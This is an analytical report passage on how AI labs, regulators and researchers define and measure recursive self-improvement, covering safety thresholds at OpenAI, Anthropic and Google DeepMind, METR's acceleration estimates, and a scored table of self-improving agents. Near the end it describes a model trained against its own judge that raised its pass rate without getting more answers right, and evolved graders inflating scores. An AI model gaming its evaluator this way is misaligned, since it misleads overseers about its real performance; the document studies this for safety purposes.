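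*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. On September 1, OpenAI still cited the April 2025 update in *Path to Astra* when it classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. The framework prescribes the same conditional halt for that category as for self-improvement, and OpenAI responded by preparing stronger safeguards for the model's release. So a Critical rating for self-improvement would not necessarily end a project.

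OpenAI also has research milestones that are separate from its safety thresholds. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it wants to have an automated researcher that could set its own research questions. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That seems equivalent to giving each researcher three of the assistants in the High level's definition, but an agent's workday may be worth much less than an engineer's.

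### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because it is easier to measure and partly because faster AI progress could soon lead to the other dangers.

A company can replace its researchers without moving any faster, and it can speed up without replacing them, so Anthropic accepts either as enough. The replacement test is met if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The speed test, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", has three requirements:

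- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
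- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple in a year, their combined gain would be ninefold. At double the rate, it would be 81-fold, not 18-fold. Anthropic clarified this wording after readers noticed that an earlier version could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is an easier target, because twice the research input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

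Anthropic's threshold of two is lower than OpenAI's of five, but crossing it has milder consequences. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and complete logs of critical development work. AI would search these logs for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

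### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has a similar pair of levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at about the same total cost.

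Google DeepMind researchers use a much broader idea of recursion in *From AGI to ASI*. They include AI that selects or writes better training data for the next generation of models, which they think is plausibly happening already. They also recommend tracking numerical indicators of how far AI has automated AI research, which would help with thresholds of either kind.

| Threshold | What it measures | Which of the six conditions it uses |
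|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, leading indicator | Skill at research, compared with people | None directly, though "fully automated" suggests autonomy |
| OpenAI, lagging indicator | Five times the 2024 pace, for months | Part of sustained returns: gains per month, not for equal effort |
| Anthropic, replacement | Ability to do all the research staff's work | Part of autonomy, since that work includes choosing what to keep |
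| Anthropic, speed | Twice the pace, plausibly due to AI and likely to rise | Part of sustained returns |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace compared with the past | None |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to do any one team's work | Part of autonomy |

None of the thresholds requires self-application, even though OpenAI's uses the words "recursively self improving".

### Speed without a loop

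Suppose a lab's models gain 10 points a year on some scale. The lab then licenses a coding agent from another company, and its models start to gain 20 points a year. The agent never changes, and the lab's own models never do any research. AI has doubled the lab's pace, but no improved system has helped make the next one.

Anthropic's third requirement should exclude this case, because nothing about an unchanging agent makes further acceleration likely. But applying that requirement means making a judgment about the future, and in the first year or two the lab's records would look much like those of a lab whose models were helping to build their successors. OpenAI's lagging indicator doesn't exclude the case if the agent is fast enough.

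A system can also be recursive and fail every speed test. STOP, for example, worked only on small puzzles and had no effect on the pace of AI development.

The argument for testing speed anyway is that speed makes the process dangerous. OpenAI says it worries that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight could identify them. Overseers would face much the same problem whether an unchanging agent or a recursive loop was responsible. A speed test is also harder to get around than a test for a loop. A developer could nominally break a loop by having a person approve each new version, but development would continue at the same pace unless the reviews caused real delays.

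Testing for recursion directly would also be very expensive. Weco couldn't afford enough runs to compare two improvers that only edited a scaffold. The equivalent swap test for frontier models would require an old model and a new one to each develop a successor. By contrast, a company can estimate its pace from benchmark scores it already has.

There is also a good argument for a threshold based on how much AI speeds up research, rather than on whether it can replace researchers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up greatly before AI could do all of it. A threshold that measured only replacement would miss such a speedup.

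These seem like good reasons to base safeguards on speed, but a company that crosses a speed threshold has not shown that its system is recursively self-improving.

### How METR measured the pace

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed data on training compute, staffing and the performance of models, including unreleased ones. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

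The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Possible explanations are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

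METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably influenced the speedup in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.18, and the actual pace is about 1.6 times that. By METR's central figures, then, the pace is nearly double the old one but well short of double what Anthropic would now expect without AI's help. Anthropic's policy requires both comparisons, although it is not entirely clear whether the expected rate should allow for recent growth in staff and computing power.

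None of these estimates is close to OpenAI's factor of five. The baselines differ slightly, but METR would have been surprised by any figure outside the range of about 1.3 to 3.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Even the benchmark trend depends on private data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump with no change in the underlying rate. That argument is hard to sustain when internal models are included.

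### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic had come close to its threshold before. In its public risk report in August, it described an acceleration "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

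METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the later assessment and thought the threshold had been crossed by November.

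A confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. A company that waited for observed progress to show whether the factor had reached 2 could wait a long time, and the evidence would be old when it arrived, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has been done.

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the declaration on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the declaration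 was about where the company's research is heading, not about a particular model.

Zinner argues that letting expectations count makes sense when evidence lags behind the research. That seems right for a safety rule, because extra security is more useful before the acceleration than after it. But because expectations count, the declaration is weak evidence about any of the six conditions, which concern what a system has done. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them.

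### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*When AI Builds Itself*, which the Anthropic Institute published earlier in 2026, describes three possible futures. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they are as follows:

- AI remains less capable than the best human engineers.
- AI keeps speeding up software engineering, but people stay in control of developing new models. Anthropic considers this the most likely.
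- AI becomes capable of improving itself.

Anthropic could meet its speed threshold in the second scenario, in which people keep control of the research. If AI doubled the pace of progress under those conditions, the company would have reached "dramatic acceleration" but not what it describes as AI improving itself.

The report's evidence is mostly about engineering. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code as in early 2023. Between September 2025 and May 2026, the share of open-ended coding problems that Claude could solve rose from under 20% to 76%. A language model decided which problems were open-ended, meaning that neither the solution nor the standard for success was clear at the start. Success on such problems is more relevant to research than the line count is, but the figure still measures how well Claude does tasks that people give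 it. Critics of the report stressed the difference between an agent that answers engineers' requests and one that manages the whole effort.

### What a ban would cover

Defining recursive self-improvement is harder for lawmakers than for companies, because a law has to apply even to developers who oppose it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason.

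The reach of a ban on recursive self-improvement would depend on how the law defined the term. If it counted any AI that builds better AI, the ban would cover AIDE² and arguably AlphaEvolve, which are a long way from superintelligence. If it counted only AI that improves itself with no human involvement, a developer could comply by having a person approve each version.

Using Anthropic's speed test would avoid both problems, but the test measures the rate of progress of a company's whole research program, so there may be no particular system to ban. Regulators would also need a baseline and regular access to unreleased models. METR's experience suggests that even with such access, the estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica thinks METR's findings make it more urgent to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement for the purposes of regulation.

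The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, defines recursive self-improvement by structure instead of speed. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* applies the term to a system that improves its own architecture, training or code enough to become "meaningfully more capable", and "then uses that improved version to make further improvements". This requires persistence and self-application. The institute also calls the result "a compounding feedback loop", which suggests improver gain and perhaps sustained returns as well. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses how to distinguish this from routine AI development in practice and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

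The requirement to use the improved version decides most cases under this definition. Fine-tuning a chatbot every night with an unchanging training program is routine development, and so is AIDE²'s main run. Hyperagents' runs qualify as recursive self-improvement whenever an edited improver makes the next edit. This definition matches the distinction between self-improvement and recursive self-improvement better than any of the company thresholds do.

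This criterion is less useful for frontier labs, where some self-application is now routine. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. The phrase "meaningfully more capable" is meant to separate trivial cases from important ones, but it doesn't specify how large the improvement must be. The institute acknowledges that there is no agreement on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause, and expects recursive self-improvement to develop gradually, not in one breakthrough.

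### Whose self?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to. When Claude writes most of a lab's code and people decide what to build, it isn't obvious that anything is improving itself. The model that does the work also isn't the model that gets improved, since its successor has different weights.

Salvaggio doubts that this can be answered from METR's numbers. The benchmarks consist of problems whose answers a computer can check, and companies train their models on this kind of problem. Models could therefore improve on the benchmarks without improving at the other skills that a self-improving researcher would need. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' human authors graded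 the results. The agents could do the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

This is a good reason to doubt that those agents could have run a research program alone. It matters less to whether a lab that uses them is improving recursively, because people in the lab can supply the missing judgment. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* sets a goal of finding ways for people "to remain part of the self-improvement loop", which would be contradictory if the loop had to consist only of AI.

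If the "self" in "self-improving" is the whole lab, including its people, the loop is real but the label applies too broadly. Any company that spends its revenue on better tools, and uses them to develop better products, would be improving itself in the same sense. If the self is only the model, it is hard for a system to qualify while people choose the experiments. Anthropic's requirement that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling avoids this choice, because it allows people to stay in the loop and depends on how much of the extra speed comes from the AI. Regulators would do better to consider that share than whether the system has a self, although the best public estimate of it so far is METR's guess of 80%.

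## How the agents of 2023 to 2026 score on the six conditions

Published research agents are easier to judge against the six conditions than a company's whole research program, because their developers describe each cycle in enough detail for outsiders to check one condition at a time.

### The scoring rule

A reader can check a system for persistence, self-application and autonomy from human selection by following one cycle from start to finish, because these conditions depend on how the system works. Judging improver gain, generality and sustained returns takes an experiment, since they depend on what the changes achieve. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades evidence for recursion in a similar way. Its lowest grade, "mechanism only", is for a system that could change its improver but has no measured result. The next two grades are for results without a proper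 control and results with one.

| Condition | Met | Partly met |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The system uses its changes on later tasks | Only some changes last |
| Self-application | The changed system makes the next change, including changes to the part that makes changes | It makes only some kinds of change, or only within one task |
| Improver gain | From the same start, with the same allowance, a later improver beats an earlier one | Letting the improver change beats freezing it over a whole run |
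| Generality | Gains hold in a domain that played no part in selection | Gains hold only on new tasks of a similar kind |
| Autonomy from human selection | An automatic process picks every surviving change | People pick some of them |
| Sustained returns | Gains per cycle, for equal effort, hold steady or rise over many cycles | They do so for only a few cycles |

"Not met" means the design rules the condition out or the evidence goes against it. "Not tested" means the system might meet the condition, but nobody has published a suitable experiment. Chen and colleagues likewise count a missing control as absent, not failed, in their census of 114 studies.

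### Five more agents

*Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, describes a progression in what self-improving systems optimize, from prompts to workflows, then scaffold code, and finally the optimizer's own code. Promptbreeder is near the start.

*Promptbreeder* (2023) describes a system that rewrites prompts for a frozen model. Each task-prompt, which tells the model how to approach a type of question, is paired with a mutation-prompt, which tells the model how to rewrite the task-prompt. If *P* is a task-prompt and *M* its mutation-prompt, the new task-prompt is *P′* = LLM(*M* + *P*), where the plus sign joins two pieces of text. Mutation-prompts change in much the same way, with *M′* = LLM(*H* + *M*), where *H* is a "hyper-mutation prompt". The model uses the changed mutation-prompts to write the next task-prompts, but *H* stays the same. Accuracy on batches of training questions determines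 which prompts survive. On grade-school math, the best prompt reached 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for OPRO, another automatic prompt optimizer.

ADAS, short for automated design of agentic systems, comes from a 2024 paper by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune. A "meta agent" writes new agents in code, tests them on validation questions and adds them to an archive, which it reads before writing the next one. The best agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points on math problems. The meta agent never changes, so none of the agents it designs goes on to write the next one.

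Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, reads its own code from the computer's memory and replaces parts of it while running, and the changed agent then makes the next change. It can even replace the code that decides on and carries out replacements. It uses its scores on a task as feedback and chooses its own next step. On a set of multilingual math problems it reached 64.2%, compared with 53.4% for the search method from ADAS.

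SICA, or A Self-Improving Coding Agent, is a 2025 system by Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison. It edits its own codebase. Versions are ranked by a benchmark score that also accounts for cost and speed, and the best version so far makes the next edit. On a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks it solved rose from 17% to 53%.

Live-SWE-agent, which Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues released in 2025, changes itself during a single job. It starts with little more than a command line and writes its own tools, such as a script for editing files, while it tries to fix a bug. The agent writes a tool when it expects the tool to help, and doesn't use benchmark scores to choose among tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 75.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.6% for the simple agent it was based on. A new tool can help it write another during the same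 job, but it doesn't keep its tools for the next bug.

### The scores

| Agent | Persistence | Self-application | Improver gain | Generality | Autonomy | Sustained returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Not tested |
| STOP | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Met | Not tested |
| ADAS | Met | Not met | Not met | Met | Met | Not tested |
| Gödel Agent | Met | Met | Not tested | Partly | Met | Not tested |
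| SICA | Met | Met | Not tested | Not tested | Met | Not tested |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Met | Met | Partly | Partly | Met | Not tested |
| AlphaEvolve | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not tested |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | Met | Met | Not tested | Partly | Met | Not tested |
| Live-SWE-agent | Not met | Partly | Not tested | Not tested | Met | Not tested |
| Hyperagents | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
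| AIDE² | Met | Not met | Not tested | Met | Met | Not met |

**Self-application.** The Darwin Gödel Machine gets full marks because each changed agent wrote the next edit and could edit its own editing tools, although a separate model chose what each agent should change. Promptbreeder gets only a partial mark because its mutation-prompts never rewrite mutation-prompts. AlphaEvolve also gets a partial mark, for its optional evolving instructions, which shape later proposals within a run. AIDE² used an improved agent as the improver only once, in the ignition test, after the main run had produced that agent.

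**Improver gain.** The marks for STOP and Hyperagents are the most generous in the table. In both, a later improver beat the original from the same start, but at improving other programs, not improvers. Chen and colleagues accept STOP's comparison but reject the one for Hyperagents, because Hyperagents moved the task solver to the new domain along with the improver. That objection doesn't apply to the Hyperagents runs that moved only the improver, which gained nearly as much.

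Promptbreeder gets a partial mark for improver gain because runs with frozen mutation-prompts generally did worse. Gödel Agent outperformed the search method from ADAS, but this doesn't earn it a partial mark, because the comparison is between two different systems at different costs. Showing improver gain would require comparing an early version of Gödel Agent with a late one.

AIDE² counts as untested because the ignition test compared AIDE-47 with AIDE-human and not with its starting version, AIDE-0. Chen and colleagues treat the test as a proper comparison with an inconclusive result, which is fair for deciding whether to promote AIDE-47.

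**Generality.** ADAS passes because agents it designed for math also did well on reading and science questions. Its developers chose which agents to transfer by test accuracy, which probably inflated the math scores more than the scores in the new domains. Hyperagents passes because it transferred to mathematics grading, although that task resembles the paper review it had practiced on. SICA's main result comes from the same tasks used to choose its versions, so it could reflect real improvement, lucky scores or both.

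**Sustained returns.** Hyperagents and AIDE² fail this condition because their gains shrank as the runs went on. Their tasks or base models may have limited the gains, but the condition applies regardless of the cause.

### What most agents share and what none has shown

Ten of the eleven agents meet the persistence condition, and ten meet the autonomy condition. Both conditions are easy to meet, because any program that scores its attempts automatically and saves the best one meets them. They therefore don't distinguish a Gödel machine from a program that tunes a website's settings overnight. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) observes that recent agents rewrite different things but mostly accept a change either because the model judges it useful or because a single overall score goes up.

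Six agents fully meet the self-application condition. Whether an agent meets it is mostly up to its developers. Weco could have made each accepted version of AIDE² the improver, but this might not have helped, because an agent that edits itself can also damage its ability to edit. Failing the condition therefore doesn't indicate poor engineering, though it does rule out recursion.

The table's evidence for improver gain comes from two experiments, both with limitations, and tests outside the table don't make the case much stronger. Chen and colleagues found four claims of improver gain that were backed by a matched comparison. One comes from MASS, in which one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimizer. AI judges scored its results as improvements, but its scores fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1 on two benchmarks with executable tests.

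Many of the marks also depend on a single run. Of the 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving, 66 ran the loop only once or don't give the number of runs. Chen and colleagues coded nine of the eleven agents in the table, all but the Huxley–Gödel Machine and Live-SWE-agent. Of those nine, only STOP and Hyperagents repeated the whole loop and checked the results using something other than the scores that guided it.

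No agent has shown sustained returns. ECG-RSI, a system in the census that improves a model for reading heart traces, had clearly diminishing returns. Over three rounds, the model's error rate on the data that guided the changes fell from 39.6% to 21.3%, which alone would have given little reason to expect a stall. But its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third.

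Such a pattern may arise because a system can get much better at searching without being able to reach anything new. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, demonstrates this with small programs that combine eight yes-or-no inputs through seven logical operators. A repair agent had to find the operators that produced a given target. It needed 1,094 checks on average when it tried candidates blindly, and about ten when it used each failed check to rule out other candidates, but both methods could reach the same 2,187 targets. Letting the agent edit all seven operators instead of four, by contrast, raised the number of reachable targets from 81 to 2,187.

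Improver gain of the first kind eventually runs out, however large it is. An agent that can rewrite its scaffold but not its base model or evaluator may also run out of improvements, although nobody knows how many useful scaffolds remain to be found. A swap test wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of gain, since both produce a better result from the same start.

### How far the verdict depends on the definition

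Definitions published in 2026 would divide these agents very differently. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) has one of the loosest, allowing recursive self-improvement to include any iterative process by which a system improves its own future performance. The paper uses a narrower term, "recursive self-design", when an AI-driven process proposes changes to an agent, outside feedback affects which versions are kept, and later rounds can build on them. It names the Darwin Gödel Machine as the closest match. AIDE²'s main run appears to qualify too, since these conditions don't require the agent to make the changes to itself.

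Zhou and colleagues require only that a system modify itself and keep using the result. A strict reading of this requirement excludes ADAS and AIDE². But their survey of recursive methods also covers "teacher" updates, in which a separate component rewrites the agent, as when the prompt optimizer GEPA revises another system's instructions. If a teacher counts as part of the system, ADAS and AIDE² qualify.

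Other definitions require a kept change to alter how later changes are made. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, calls a process recursive when accepted changes alter the improver "or its effective search space", and excludes mere repetition of a fixed reflection prompt. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also requires the improver to be revised, but accepts recursion within one component of it, so Promptbreeder would qualify.

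Yang's definition is stricter than Zhou and colleagues' in one respect. In the six-game test of Hyperagents, the system kept changes to itself, but none of them affected the improver. Those runs meet Zhou and colleagues' definition and fail Yang's main requirement, but they could still qualify under Yang's phrase about search space. The ADAS meta agent reads its archive before each proposal, so every agent it adds changes what it is likely to propose next. The same is true of AIDE² and almost any evolutionary search. If that effect is enough to qualify, Yang's definition excludes very little, so it seems better to require a change to the improver itself.

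| What the definition requires | Agents that pass | Agents that depend on the reading |
|---|---|---|
| The system helps modify itself, and the result makes further changes | Promptbreeder, STOP, Gödel Agent, SICA, both Gödel machines, Hyperagents | ADAS and AIDE² (a separate improver); AlphaEvolve (only its instructions change); Live-SWE-agent (only within a job) |
| Kept changes alter the improver | Promptbreeder, STOP, Gödel Agent, SICA, both Gödel machines | Hyperagents (not in every run); ADAS and AIDE² (only through their archives); AlphaEvolve; Live-SWE-agent |
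| Self-application, plus a test showing improver gain | STOP, Hyperagents | Promptbreeder and the Darwin Gödel Machine (whole-run comparisons only) |
| Improver gain across several generations | None | None |
| The system also changes its own evaluator, with no fixed outside standard | None | None |

The fourth row is Sunehag's criterion, under which each successor must be a more efficient improver than the system before it. Changing some part of the current system must also change how it produces its successor, to show that the system contributed. STOP and Hyperagents come closest, but each compared evolved improvers only with the original. Meeting the criterion would require repeating the comparison between each version and its successor.

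SICA's classification depends on which row of the table is used. It counts as recursive under the first two rows but only as self-improving under the third, for which nobody has run the necessary test. Gong and colleagues use it as an example of persistent modification.

The last row is "open-ended" recursive self-improvement, a term from the survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues (not the group behind the census). All eleven agents fail it because people chose the fixed benchmarks used to judge them. This includes Hyperagents, which changes part of the improvement process.

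Some newer systems do change their evaluators. The census found 14 among its 90 self-described recursive systems, and eight of those 14 had no reported fixed outside reference for the changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops agents and graders together, but checks each new grader against a fixed outside reference, either human labels or objective results. Its evolved proof-writing agent appeared to beat a human-engineered one when the judging panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the two agents scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

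Meeting the last definition could therefore be a warning sign. In a self-play experiment by Chenyu Zhou, a model trained against its own judge. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at 0.20.
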